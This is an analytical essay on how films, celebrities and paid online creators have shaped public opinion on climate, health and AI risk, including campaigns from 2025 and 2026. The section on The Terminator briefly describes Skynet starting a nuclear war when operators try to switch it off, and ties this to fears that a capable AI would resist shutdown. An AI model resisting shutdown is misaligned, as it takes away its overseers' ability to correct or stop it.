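Davis Guggenheim's 2006 documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* shows former vice-president Al Gore giving a slide show about climate change. Its style is close to the analytical one that critics blame for the AI safety community's problems, although Gore mixes the graphs with stories about his family. Jessica Nolan (2010) found that people who had just watched it knew more about global warming, were more concerned and were more willing to reduce their emissions. But when she followed up with viewers a month later, their willingness had not necessarily led to action.

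Grant Jacobsen (2011) found evidence that *An Inconvenient Truth* led people to buy carbon offsets, which are payments to cancel out one's own emissions by funding reductions elsewhere. In the two months after the film came out, purchases rose by about 50 percent within ten miles of a cinema that showed it, relative to areas farther away. The two kinds of area had similar buying patterns at other times, so the film probably caused the difference. However, few Americans bought offsets at all, and Jacobsen found little evidence that the new customers bought them again a year later.

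Jacobsen's study is some of the best evidence that a film can change behaviour, because it uses purchase counts rather than viewers' self-reports. The purchase was also unusually easy, since a person could make it alone, in minutes, with a credit card, and people worried about AI have no similar purchase to make.

Leiserowitz told Sierra Club's *Lights, Camera, Climate* that *The Day After Tomorrow* had a bigger effect on American opinion than Gore's film "in terms of just pure numbers". A disaster film can reach people who would never pay to see a lecture. Documentaries about a cause have particular trouble reaching people who don't already support it. Big Think argues that the political documentary *Fahrenheit 9/11* and the religious drama *The Passion of the Christ* both attracted people who already agreed with them and strengthened their beliefs.

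### Satire and gallery art

Adam McKay's 2021 satire *Don't Look Up* is the film that most resembles how the AI safety community describes its own situation. Two astronomers discover that a comet will destroy the Earth, and politicians, television hosts and a technology billionaire ignore or exploit the warning. McKay meant the comet to stand for climate change. Viewers watched about 152 million hours of the film in a single week, a Netflix record at the time.

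Those hours show the size of the audience but not how the film affected it. Viewers may have become more worried about the climate, or they may have enjoyed seeing politicians they already disliked look foolish. The plot also gives them little reason to think that speaking out works, since the astronomers speak out throughout and everyone on Earth still dies. Going by research on efficacy, such a story should produce more concern than action.

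During the Paris climate summit of 2015, a festival called ArtCOP21 exhibited art across the city. Laura Kim Sommer and Christian Klöckner (2019) asked 874 visitors to 37 of the works how they felt and what the art made them think about, then sorted the works into four groups by these responses. The group that provoked the strongest emotions and the most reflection contained only three works, which showed beautiful images of nature together with solutions to environmental problems, while dystopian works provoked less of both.

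The visitors answered only once, after seeing the art, so the study cannot show how much they changed. People who go to a climate exhibition are also likely to care about the climate already. Sommer, Klöckner and colleagues later studied *Pollution Pods*, an installation of linked domes in which visitors breathed imitations of the air in several cities. Visitors' intentions to act were strong and rose slightly. The researchers also offered visitors a chance to track their own emissions, but detected no effect on what visitors did.

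### The dispute over *The Terminator*

Most people first met the idea of a dangerous AI in films. In the *Terminator* series, which began in 1984, a military computer system called Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. In the second film, it starts the war because its operators try to switch it off, which resembles one of the AI safety community's main fears, that a capable system would resist being switched off.

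Many of the community's leading communicators have nevertheless tried to keep the films out of the conversation. In explaining why, Trippenbach and colleagues grant that such films give people familiar images of losing control, but think the heroes and killer robots make an AI takeover seem like something from a story about supervillains. Viewers who have learned to picture the danger as an armed robot may also fail to recognise it in a system that has no body.

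Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* defends comparing AI risk to the films. It argues that people like talking about films, and that AI alignment problems play a major part in the *Terminator* series, although casual viewers mostly remember Arnold Schwarzenegger getting into fights. A speaker who insists that the real risk is nothing like *The Terminator* gives up an example the audience already knows, and is also partly wrong. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one member suggested that whether to use the comparison depends on the audience, because engineers and policy staff are more likely than others to find it silly.

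Research on the films' influence is thin and mostly correlational:

- Stephen Cave and colleagues (2019) asked 1,078 British people how they would explain AI to a friend. A quarter thought it meant robots.
- Karim Nader and colleagues (2022) found that Americans who considered screen portrayals of AI realistic were more likely to imagine AI as an apocalyptic robot or an emotional partner than as a tool for surveillance or a threat to jobs.
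- Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) surveyed 1,000 Americans and found that those who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons.

None of these results shows that the films make people dismiss the danger, and Young and Carpenter's suggests the opposite, though people who already fear machines may choose to watch more films about them. In recent polls, most Americans take the threat to human survival seriously after four decades of *Terminator* films, which also counts against the idea that Hollywood has made the subject ridiculous. The films have not convinced most people that the machines are the main threat, since more Americans worry about humans misusing AI.

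If the audience brings up *The Terminator*, a speaker has little reason to avoid the comparison. It would be more useful to agree that the relevant part is how Skynet reacts when people try to switch it off, and then explain that a real system could behave that way without hatred or a body.

### A proposal for a realistic film

*Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a film about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would avoid these problems by starting in the present. The story would begin in mid-2025 with clumsy AI agents and flawed chatbots, while the public was busy with wars and celebrities. Its companies and executives would closely resemble real ones. Progress would build slowly and then speed up, to give viewers a feel for exponential growth, and the world would end only in the last few minutes. People would die by plausible means, such as drones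 that society had already accepted for mundane tasks. The hope is that the film would lead to protests, mandatory safety testing and an international agreement.

The case for the film relies on *The Day After*, *The Day After Tomorrow* and *An Inconvenient Truth*, but the studies of all three support a more modest forecast. The post also cites *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film about swarms of killer drones, and credits it with starting policy debates after a screening at the United Nations, although governments had been discussing such weapons there since 2014.

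The realism is the most promising part of the plan. The German and British surveys suggest that an exaggerated disaster can leave viewers doubting the danger itself, and a recognisable beginning might prevent that. The ending is harder to defend, because if everyone dies moments before the credits, the audience has no time to learn what could have prevented it. According to the post, the film should cover safety testing and limits on computing power, but a film could mention these policies without convincing viewers that they can help bring them about.

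One reply shows how difficult this is. It outlines a story whose narrator rewinds time whenever humanity dies out. He studies alignment, joins an AI company, protests and calls his representatives, and the world still ends. The last timeline offers some hope, as governments negotiate a pact to launch nuclear weapons at anyone who builds superintelligence. The story could make an exciting film, but it would teach viewers that protesting and calling a representative do not work.

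Money is another obstacle. *The Day After Tomorrow* cost about $125 million to make and perhaps $50 million more to market, according to Reusswig and colleagues. One commenter on the post, citing an acquaintance, put all spending on AI alignment at around $150 million. Another pointed out that Hollywood is the obvious source of funds and that at least two films about misaligned AI were already in production, including a thriller directed by Joe Wright. Commercial studios can reach far more people than a campaign could afford to, but the studios decide how the films end.

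### *The AI Doc*

The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* reached cinemas first. It premiered at the Sundance Film Festival on 27 January 2026 and opened in the United States on 27 March. Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell directed it, and Focus Features lists Daniel Kwan, one of the makers of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, among the producers. In the film, Roher is about to become a father and asks leading figures in AI what kind of world his child will live in. The approach is personal and emotional, and it presents the threat as one to an identifiable child.

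Silverstein (2026), in *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, writes that the premiere audience responded with something between a laugh and a gasp when Sam Altman of OpenAI said on screen that he wasn't scared and was expecting a child too. Critics mostly liked the film, which has 89 percent approval on Rotten Tomatoes from 53 reviews and 87 percent from audience members. Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, writes that people need to discuss the use of AI more often.

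Others found the film too even-handed. FilmSpeak's review called it fairly effective but complained that it let Altman come across as an excited father-to-be and left out the lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Big Picture Big Sound considered it a solid primer that was not quite focused enough. A sympathetic portrait of an executive gives viewers less to be angry about, which matters for mobilisation because the British trial of AI messages linked anger with willingness to act.

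Few people saw *The AI Doc* in cinemas. It took $1,271,825 in the United States, according to The Numbers, just over half of it in the opening weekend. At about $12 a ticket, that is roughly 106,000 admissions, or one for every 3,200 Americans. *The Day After* reached around a thousand times as many people in one evening. More people have since been able to watch *The AI Doc* at home, and clips can reach more people than the full film.

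Ticket sales and reviews don't show whether the film changed anyone's mind, and national polls are too imprecise to detect an effect from such a small cinema audience. If every ticket had gone to an unconcerned person who then became concerned, the share of concerned people nationally would have risen by about 0.03 percentage points. A documentary of this size could still matter if it reached a few influential viewers, as *The Day After* reached Reagan, or if it gave local groups a reason to meet. Measuring that would require tracking what people did after attending screenings.

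## What celebrity advocacy has achieved on other issues

Famous people already have an audience, which a documentary such as *The AI Doc* has to find. Researchers have measured the public response when an actor wrote about her surgery, when another actor spoke about the climate at the Oscars, and when a talk-show host endorsed a presidential candidate. All three drew large responses, though not always from the people who most needed the message. But surveys about charities suggest that most of the public barely notices their famous supporters.

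### How fame might persuade

The simplest explanation for a celebrity's influence is that more people hear the message. Fame also attracts journalists. *Does celebrity involvement in public health campaigns deliver long term benefit?* quotes a Sydney health reporter who said, "Experts are fine, but they are not a living thing."

Other explanations concern how the audience feels about the star. People who have watched an actor for years may feel they know her, although she has never heard of them. Psychologists call this a parasocial relationship, and it may lead fans to listen to her as they would to a friend. Their trust in the star may also extend to the cause. *Towards an international understanding of the power of celebrity persuasions* (Brockington, 2015) describes several theories of how this happens in advertising. In some, endorsers persuade when they seem attractive, trustworthy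 and expert, or when their image suits the product. In another, people come to associate whatever a star stands for in public with the things the star endorses.

A campaign may get one of these benefits without the others. A singer can reach a hundred million people who see no reason to trust her on machine learning, and a respected actor can persuade the readers of an interview but reach only a few thousand people.

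### Angelina Jolie and genetic testing

On 14 May 2013 the actor Angelina Jolie wrote in the New York Times that she had had both breasts removed as a precaution, because she carried a mutation in the BRCA1 gene that greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Desai and Jena (2016), in *Do celebrity endorsements matter?*, used the insurance records of 9.5 million American women to count BRCA tests in the 15 working days before the article and the 15 after. The daily rate rose from 0.71 to 1.13 tests per 100,000 women. In the same weeks of 2012 it fell from 0.58 to 0.55, so the rise was not seasonal. After subtracting the 2012 change, the increase was 0.45 tests per 100,000 women, or 64 percent of the rate before the article.

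This came to about 4,500 extra tests in 15 days, according to the Genomics Education Programme's *Genomics and the ‘Angelina Jolie effect’*. But the overall rate of mastectomies did not change, and among women who took the test, the share who went on to have one fell from 10 to 7 percent. Many of the newly tested women were therefore probably not at high risk. Cancer Research UK's *Breast cancer gene testing in the US rose after Angelina Jolie announcement* (2016) concluded that celebrities reach many people but not necessarily those who most need the information. The article may still have reached some of those women. If 164 women take a test where 100 did before, 7 percent of them is about 11 women, compared with 10 before.

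Liede, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-reducing mastectomy rates in the US*, disputed the finding about surgery. Using the same database, they followed women from 1997 to 2016 and stopped counting those diagnosed with breast or ovarian cancer, whose operations would be treatment rather than prevention. The rate of preventive mastectomies grew by 0.2 percent a month before the article and by 0.9 percent a month afterwards. The change appeared among women with no record of a BRCA test, and it weakened when the researchers left out women with very early, non-invasive tumours. Jolie's story may have had most effect on women with these tumours, who already had reason to worry. Several of the researchers worked for the drug company Amgen. Other changes in medicine could also have contributed over so many years. Insurance records rarely note a family history of cancer, so neither team could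 see directly who was at risk.

In Britain the article seems to have reached the right people more often. *The Angelina Jolie effect*, a study of 21 family history clinics and genetics services, found that referrals in June and July 2013 were nearly two and a half times their earlier level, though new official guidelines on familial breast cancer also came out that June. *Longer term effects of the Angelina Jolie effect* (Evans, Wisely and colleagues, 2015) then reported more preventive mastectomies among women with BRCA mutations and others at high risk. Clinic staff may have made the difference, because they could tell which women needed help and which needed only reassurance.

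Jolie was describing her own body, and a worried reader could ask a doctor about a test the next morning. Few campaigners have these advantages, and an actor who warns about human extinction has neither.

### Leonardo DiCaprio at the Oscars

Leonardo DiCaprio used his Oscar acceptance speech on 28 February 2016 to call climate change the most urgent threat facing the human species, with about 34.5 million people watching live. *Big Data Sensors of Organic Advocacy* (Leas, Althouse and colleagues, 2016) compared the number of tweets, searches and news articles about the climate with a forecast, based on earlier trends, of how many there would have been without the speech. More than 250,000 tweets mentioned climate change or global warming that day, 636 percent more than forecast. That increase was about five times the increase on Earth Day 2015 and about three times the average daily increase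 during the Paris climate summit.

Google searches for "climate change" were 261 percent above the forecast on the day of DiCaprio's speech, 78 percent above it the next day and 39 percent above it four days later. People looked up what he had mentioned, such as the "hottest year", but not related subjects he had left out, such as electric cars. News coverage showed no clear increase, so in this case the attention did not come through the press.

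The study is good evidence that a speech can make people curious, because the searches matched the speech so closely that coincidence is unlikely. However, it measured only attention. A tweet that mocked DiCaprio counted as much as one that agreed with him, and nobody checked whether the people who searched changed their minds or took any action. The surge also came to only about 320,000 searches, fewer than one for every hundred live viewers. Leas and colleagues found little sign that climate scientists had made use of the interest, probably because they didn't know how much there was. As with *The Day After Tomorrow*, a campaign that isn't ready beforehand will miss most of it.

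### Oprah Winfrey and Barack Obama

The best evidence that a celebrity can change political behaviour concerns Oprah Winfrey, who endorsed Barack Obama in May 2007, before the contest for the Democratic presidential nomination. When Winfrey chose *Anna Karenina* for her book club in 2004, sales rose from about 12,000 copies in three months to 643,000. In *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?*, Garthwaite and Moore (2012) asked whether she could similarly increase support for a candidate. They used her magazine's 2005 circulation to estimate how many fans she had in each of 2,610 counties, then tested whether Obama did better where she had more fans, after allowing for differences in race, income, education and many other factors.

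Garthwaite and Moore estimate that Oprah Winfrey's endorsement brought Barack Obama about a million votes in the 2008 Democratic primaries, or 3 percent of those cast in the states they studied. The plausible range runs from about 420,000 to 1.6 million. Even the lowest figure is larger than Obama's lead over Hillary Clinton in those states, which was about 279,000 votes.

The method compares counties rather than individual voters, so the estimate would be too high if counties with many Winfrey readers favored Obama for other reasons. Garthwaite and Moore checked for this. Circulation of Winfrey's magazine did not predict support for Democrats in earlier Senate elections, and circulation of similar magazines did not predict support for Obama in the same way. The number of Obama donors also rose more after the endorsement in the counties with the most Winfrey readers. These checks make the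 result credible, though they can't rule out every hidden difference between counties.

Winfrey was also an exceptional case, and Garthwaite and Moore treat their estimate as an upper limit for celebrities in general. She had never endorsed a candidate before. The election was within one party, between candidates with similar policies, so her fans could follow her without giving up any political belief. When Winfrey backed Kamala Harris in 2024, Garthwaite told Northwestern University that the situation was different because the candidates now differed on policy. A campaign to restrain AI companies also asks people to take a side on policy.

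### Averages from experiments

Famous successes are a biased sample of celebrity endorsements, because few people study the ones that nobody noticed. A 2017 meta-analysis of 46 experiments, with 10,357 participants, compared celebrity endorsements with other kinds of endorsement or none. Across all the outcomes, celebrities made no detectable difference. They improved people's attitude to the product or cause by 0.24 standard deviations compared with no endorsement, but they did worse than a seal of quality or an award.

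Effects varied widely around the average. The statistical model predicted an improvement of 0.90 standard deviations when a male actor who suited the product simply used it, and an even larger loss when a female model who did not suit the product openly recommended it. In general, open recommendations worked less well than quiet use, perhaps because people resist when they notice that someone is trying to persuade them. This is awkward for a campaign about AI, because its supporters have no product to use on screen and have to say what worries them.

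Most of these experiments used printed advertisements and measured attitudes or intentions straight afterwards. Brockington found that American students made up 58 percent of all the participants in 83 published papers on celebrity advertising. This matters because, in data from an earlier review, a celebrity made a statistically significant difference in 80 percent of the tests on Americans but only 43 percent of those on people elsewhere.

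### Distant causes and the British public

In *Signifying the public*, Brockington and Spencer Henson report on two surveys of the British public, of 1,111 and 1,999 people, and nine focus groups. Sixty-six percent of respondents could not link a celebrity to any of seven well-known charities the researchers named, including Oxfam, Amnesty International and the Red Cross, according to *Celebrity promotion of charities 'is largely ineffective', says research* (2014). Marketing Week's *Celebrity endorsements fail to boost engagement with charities* (2014) reported that three-quarters said they had never responded to celebrity advocacy in any way. In the focus groups, most people traced their support for a charity to something in their own family or life.

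Pew Research Center's *Do Political Endorsements Matter?* found that nearly seven in ten Americans said celebrity endorsements would not affect their vote. Oprah Winfrey's endorsement still seems to have moved a million votes, which is compatible with the poll because a million was only a small share of the total. The poll answers probably understate the effect, since people are poor judges of what influences them.

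Brockington also found that 74 percent of respondents thought other people paid more attention to celebrities than they did, while 3 percent thought others paid less. Most of them must have misjudged either their own attention or other people's. Campaign staff may also overestimate how much attention the public pays to celebrities, which could lead them to overvalue a famous supporter.

Fans are not necessarily good recruits either. Brockington reports that the people most interested in celebrities, generally young women, were the least interested in celebrities' good causes. They liked celebrity news partly because it wasn't worthy or political. Markham (2014), in *The Divergent Uses of Celebrity*, similarly found that the people most interested in celebrity were the least likely to take part in any form of politics. A star might therefore bring AI risk to people whom researchers don't reach,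 yet prompt few of them to write to politicians.

Celebrities have more obvious power over politicians. One campaigner told Brockington that when a celebrity comes along, "Suddenly you are meeting with the chief of staff" rather than a junior aide. Politicians enjoy the meeting and the publicity, and they may take the star's fame as a sign that the public cares. In June 2020 the footballer Marcus Rashford, who had relied on free school meals as a child, asked the British government to keep feeding poor children over the summer, and ministers gave way within days. Rashford doesn't deserve all the credit, because other campaigners had been pressing for the same thing. But he had a personal story and a demand that ministers could grant at once. ControlAI gathered signatures without a celebrity, but having one might have helped it get the first signatures sooner.

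### Musicians and actors against nuclear technology

The anti-nuclear campaigns of 1979 to 1983 are the closest precedent for artists warning about a technology that could kill vast numbers of people. In March 1979 Jane Fonda starred in *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a cover-up at a nuclear power station. Twelve days after its release, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That September Musicians United for Safe Energy, whose founders included Jackson Browne, Bonnie Raitt and Graham Nash, held five nights of concerts at Madison Square Garden in New York. Bruce Springsteen played, and nearly 200,000 people came to a rally in the city that week. Fonda and her husband, the activist Tom Hayden, toured the country giving speeches.

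The musicians drew crowds and raised money for local anti-nuclear groups, but they joined an existing movement and did not stop the industry on their own. Protesters had occupied the site of a planned reactor at Seabrook, New Hampshire, two years earlier. American utilities had also nearly stopped ordering reactors before the concerts, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. The accident then frightened people more than a concert could.

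The campaign to freeze nuclear weapons developed in a similar order. Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, wrote its founding appeal in 1980, and organisers took it to churches, town meetings and state ballots. The movement was already large when Springsteen, Browne and Linda Ronstadt sang at the Central Park rally in June 1982. The actors Paul Newman and Charlton Heston debated the freeze on television, with Newman for it and Heston against it.

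The political scientist David Meyer attributes much of the movement's sudden growth to the Reagan administration, whose arms build-up and talk of surviving a nuclear war alarmed people who had not protested before. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives more credit to the movement's peace groups, doctors, scientists and clergy. Neither treats the stars as the main cause. The stars may well have made the rallies larger, but there was no similar rally without them for comparison.

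### The price of a famous post

Browne and Newman gave their time to a cause they believed in, but a campaign that has to pay for attention must also consider the price. When members of the Effective Altruism Forum discussed whether to approach celebrities, one of them used an online tool to compare the singer Justin Bieber with The Physics Girl, who makes science videos for a large online following. The figures are for Instagram and appear to date from about 2022, so today's prices and audiences will differ. The engagement rate is the share of followers who react to a post, for example by liking or commenting on it.

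| | Justin Bieber | The Physics Girl |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | 233 million | 146,489 |
| Engagement rate | 0.18% | 3.51% |
| Reactions per post | about 419,000 | about 5,100 |
| Estimated price per post | $463,948 to $773,246 | $440 to $733 |
| Price per reaction | $1.11 to $1.84 | $0.09 to $0.14 |

Each reaction to Bieber's post would cost about 13 times as much as a reaction to one by The Physics Girl. A campaign could match his total number of reactions with about 82 posts by creators with followings the size of hers, for roughly $36,000 to $60,000, but it would first have to find those creators, and many of their followers might be the same people.

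A low price per reaction doesn't show that a post is persuasive. Fans of a singer may like a post without reading the caption, and people who are persuaded by it may not react at all. Followers of a science channel may also react more because they already care about science, in which case the campaign is paying to reach people who need little persuading. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social media influencers* found that small and medium-sized influencers were better at getting engagement, while larger ones had more effect on whether people intended to buy. A campaign that chose its messengers by engagement alone could therefore choose the wrong ones. It would do better to give each messenger a separate link and count how many people use it to sign a petition or write to a representative.

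### What fame can cost a cause

A star's politics can put people off. The Washington Times (2010) reported experiments in which more than 800 American students considered invented endorsements by celebrities such as George Clooney and Madonna. In one experiment, students liked the candidate less after the endorsement and were less likely to vote for him. The scenarios were hypothetical, and Winfrey's record suggests that the result is not universal. In a doctoral dissertation on celebrity activism, Harvey found that celebrities were more likely to persuade people on less contentious issues. Liberals and conservatives in the United States have already begun to diverge on AI, so a film star with well-known liberal views may deepen the split. A campaign could also recruit stars whom conservatives admire, but its opponents can recruit stars too, as Newman's debate with Heston showed.

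Celebrities also make mistakes that experts would avoid. DiCaprio described a sudden thaw during filming in Alberta as a frightening sign of climate change, and Canadians pointed out that warm winds called chinooks have always melted snow there in winter. He later said in his Oscar speech that his film crew had to go to the southern tip of the planet to find snow. His mistake about the thaw did not affect the case for climate action, but it gave sceptics an easy story to use against it. AI is harder to explain than a thaw, and an actor who confuses a chatbot with a machine that has its own goals would give sceptics of AI risk a similar story.

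Relying on one person's reputation is also risky. In the earlier review that Brockington discusses, bad news about a celebrity was the strongest predictor that an endorsement would fail. In 1999, the Australian cricketer Shane Warne accepted a six-figure sum to give up smoking with nicotine replacement therapy. Smokers often relapse, so his struggle could have shown the public how hard it is to quit, but press photographers were more interested in catching him with a cigarette.

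## AI campaigns led by artists and online creators

Since the autumn of 2025, campaigners have recruited actors, musicians and a prince to sign statements about AI, and have paid YouTubers and TikTokers to talk about it. Some of the videos reached hundreds of times as many people as the campaigners could reach alone. Much less is known about what those people did next. Most organisers counted views or signatures, and none has published a comparison between people who saw the message and similar people who did not.

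### Proposals to recruit artists

In April 2026, the Australian arts publication ArtsHub published Nanci Nott's plea to artists. The article recommends 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, but the only campaign victory it mentions is about copyright. Australian arts groups had worked together against an exemption that would have let AI companies train on creative work without permission, and in October 2025 the government ruled it out. Those groups had two advantages that an artist singing about extinction lacks, because the artists were defending their own income and wanted one decision from one government.

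Nott also writes that an AI chatbot "blew up an Iranian girls' school" for the US military, which leaves out the people who planned and launched the strike. Sceptics could use such a claim against campaigners, much as they could use Leonardo DiCaprio's mistake about the thaw in Alberta.

A communications specialist with more than ten years in climate work has proposed a slower approach, modelled on the British charity Climate Outreach. The charity sorts the public into seven groups by their values, finds out what moves each group and whom it trusts, and offers the results and training for free. Its original survey covered 10,385 people. A version for AI would put new questions to the same seven groups, then train people to talk to sceptical adults who aren't looking for information. The proposed trainees include doctors, scientists and religious leaders, but not actors or musicians.

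The specialist expects opinion in the targeted groups to shift by only a few percentage points, or perhaps a little over ten, and predicts that the community's existing messages will do worse than messages about present harms in most of the seven groups. A survey could disprove that prediction, which makes the idea easier to judge than Nott's. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned whether a lack of public engagement is what holds AI safety back, and one suggested that policy audiences and professional groups might matter more.

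The Future of Life Institute has begun to recruit artists through Keep the Future Human, a contest for creative work that accepted entries in autumn 2025. A contest can show that artists are willing to make such work, but not what audiences think of it.

### Famous names on the superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Signers want nobody to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree that it is safe and the public agrees to go ahead. News outlets led with the celebrity signers. Engadget's headline was *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI* (Wozniak co-founded Apple). The headline of PC Gamer's *One thing most of us seem to agree on* named the actor Stephen Fry and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist. Bannon's signature makes it harder to dismiss the statement as a liberal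 cause.

The 2023 statement on extinction drew much of its force from the signatures of the heads of three leading AI companies. This time, Engadget noted, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman did not sign, nor did anyone notable from their companies. Celebrities could attract press coverage, but they couldn't replace signatories who were warning against their own product.

Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported 50,000 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 by the end of October. By June 2026 the total appears to have reached about 134,000, according to the institute's list of its open letters. If so, nearly half of the signatures arrived within the first month. Attention surged and then tapered off, as searches did after DiCaprio's Oscar speech. The count doesn't show how much the celebrities contributed, because leading AI scientists also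 signed and nobody circulated a version without the famous names.

### Pay, likeness and extinction

Artists who campaign on AI mostly talk about their work rather than human survival. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, struck for 118 days in 2023, partly to make studios ask permission and pay before using digital copies of actors. In February 2025 more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, released an album of near-silent recordings to protest against a British plan to let AI companies train on their music without a licence. Mozilla Foundation's *8 Rules for AI from Creative Communities*, a petition, asks AI developers to trace and credit the sources of a work and to leave room for "Randomness and Glitchiness".

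SAG-AFTRA's endorsement of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026 is harder to classify. The declaration's website shows the union's logo alongside those of the American Federation of Teachers, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and ControlAI and PauseAI, which campaign on extinction. Seismic and Fathom, whose surveys campaigners often quote, also endorsed it. The declaration's priorities include keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. A union that wants to protect its members' faces and voices can support both without taking a position on whether AI will kill everyone, so the endorsement is evidence of a broad coalition but doesn't show what actors think about extinction.

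The declaration also has a public petition, the campaign group Ekō's *The Human Statement*, which showed 340,000 signatures in September 2026 against a target of one million. That is about two and a half times the June total for the superintelligence statement, although Ekō relied far less on famous names. Ekō did have a large mailing list of people who already sign petitions. Its appeal also raises many more issues. Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) opens with Elon Musk and Sam Altman racing to conquer AI, then turns to spying, addicted children, energy bills and "slop", the mass-produced AI content that fills social media. It mentions AI wiping people out only in passing, and the signatures don't show which of these complaints persuaded people.

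The musician Grimes is an exception among artists because she is relaxed about AI copying but has campaigned on extinction. In 2023 she invited anyone to make songs with an AI copy of her voice in return for half the royalties. In 2026 she promoted Plz Don't Kill Us, a training camp for video makers that Gazetteer SF's *Aella wants to know how you'd defile a cow* described with some scepticism. Far more artists object to AI copying but do not campaign on extinction.

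That may help explain why PauseAI recruited almost no one from the Facebook group of 80,000 artists, whose members had come together over a threat to their work. PauseAI's copyright campaigns may have done no better because artists already had unions and trade bodies campaigning on copyright for them.

### Paying for an audience

Campaigners have had more success reaching people through creators, who make videos or posts for a large online following. ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One paid collaboration with a YouTuber drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science channel SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

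These figures show the sponsored videos' reach, but not whether viewers agreed with them. We also can't tell whether the videos were good value, because the prices aren't public. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the public has a "massive awareness gap". That described British politicians well when ControlAI began briefing them, but most Americans are already worried and need a way to act more than they need another warning.

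A sponsor can also pay to reach a presenter's audience without persuading the presenter. Hank Green, the author and YouTube star behind SciShow, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he takes several views of AI seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". *Zebras all the way down*, a critical essay on fromjason.xyz, points out that in his video *We've Lost Control of AI* Green reads the 2023 statement on extinction almost word for word but leaves out the word "extinction". Whether or not he meant to omit it, viewers heard a milder warning than the one the scientists signed. If Nate Soares of MIRI is right that a speaker's conviction makes a warning believable, hiring people who don't share the fear makes the warning less believable. But Green's doubts may make him more credible to viewers who share them.

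Campaigns have more control over a video when they help write the script. ControlAI did this with Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers. According to *RA x ControlAI video*, Miotti and Arthur Frost, one of the channel's writers, adapted a text on extinction risk, and ControlAI gave extensive feedback over several drafts.

Other funders train creators or pay for their projects. The Future of Life Institute has supported 30 projects since it launched an accelerator for digital media in 2025, and it mentions a budget of $100,000 a month on the application form. The Frame Fellowship, which Akshyae Singh co-founded, brought creators to San Francisco for eight weeks from January to March 2026 and required them to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society. One of them, Janet Oganah, mostly covers AI through work and jobs rather than extinction. She told The Philadelphia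 Inquirer that being in San Francisco "makes you realize who is not in the room." Her TikTok audience is about 70 percent women and includes many people of African descent.

Frame's founder describes the programme's results in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. The programme chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants. They produced over 260 pieces of content with an estimated seven million views, or about 27,000 per piece. Many fellows at least doubled their audience, and 60 percent later received money or contracts from groups such as ControlAI and Seismic. This support shows that the work appealed to the movement's funders, who were already convinced of AI risk.

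According to the account, fellows also started protests and built tools for contacting policymakers, and their new communities gained more than 100 sign-ups in the first week. That is tiny compared with seven million views, though the founder doesn't say how many viewers were invited to join. One lesson for the second group of fellows, who were due to start in August 2026, is to "optimize for inputs, not outcomes", meaning to make more videos and experiment faster. This is sensible advice for someone learning to make videos, but a funder who wants to know whether the videos reduce any risk has to look at outcomes.

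### A month of daily videos

Plz Don't Kill Us tried the opposite approach. In July 2026 nearly 60 creators, many of them beginners, moved into Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley where the rationalist community holds its conferences. They lived there rent-free as long as they each posted a video of at least 15 seconds every day, and anyone who missed the midnight deadline had to leave. MIRI paid part of the cost. The organisers were Ronny Fernandez, who works at Lighthaven, and Aella, a writer and sex worker with a large following among rationalists.

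Creators didn't have to mention AI. According to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, the organisers hoped that entertaining creators would pick up the concern about AI from those around them and pass it on to their audiences in their own way. They also wanted to befriend future stars. "If we ever need to call on them, then we can," said keltan, an organiser who works for MIRI. One fellow, Tyler Alterman, doubted that existing stars could simply be given the message. If the singer Ariana Grande suddenly took up AI safety, he said, it would be jarring and alienate many of her fans.

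The organisers came closest to their aim with Avalon Warren, who has more than 1.3 million followers and mostly posted about hair, make-up and fashion. During the month she made a video about the break-in at Hugging Face. Her followers were not looking for news about runaway AI agents, so she probably reached people who would never read an essay on LessWrong.

The most successful of the camp's AI videos that Transformer describes was a TikTok by Avisha NessAiver, an experienced science communicator, debunking misinformation about how much water data centres use. It drew more than six million views and 800,000 likes. In Social Change Lab's British trial, messages about environmental harm made people most willing to act, so the video may have weakened the best recruiting argument available to opponents of the industry. If the popular claim is wrong, NessAiver was right to correct it, but a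 high view count is weak evidence that a video helped the cause that paid for it.

The most viewed video was a sketch about a woman who texts her ex-boyfriend. Most of the creators never went viral. Keltan hoped the camp would beat ordinary advertising on "views per dollar", a measure by which the sketch counts for more than Warren's video.

Given freedom, the creators also produced less variety than the organisers expected. Fernandez said he would encourage anyone who wanted to argue against existential risk, but the reporter watched hundreds of the videos and never saw one that did. At a protest in San Francisco that July, posters made at the camp read "EVEN THE CEOs WILL DIE" and "WE WANT OUR GLORIOUS TRANSHUMANIST FUTURE BACK". An opera singer who took part in the camp felt "the ick" at the protest and thought it made the campaigners easy to mock. Living with people who fear extinction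 may have persuaded the creators, or they may have wanted to please their hosts, but neither influence would apply to a stranger scrolling past a 15-second clip.

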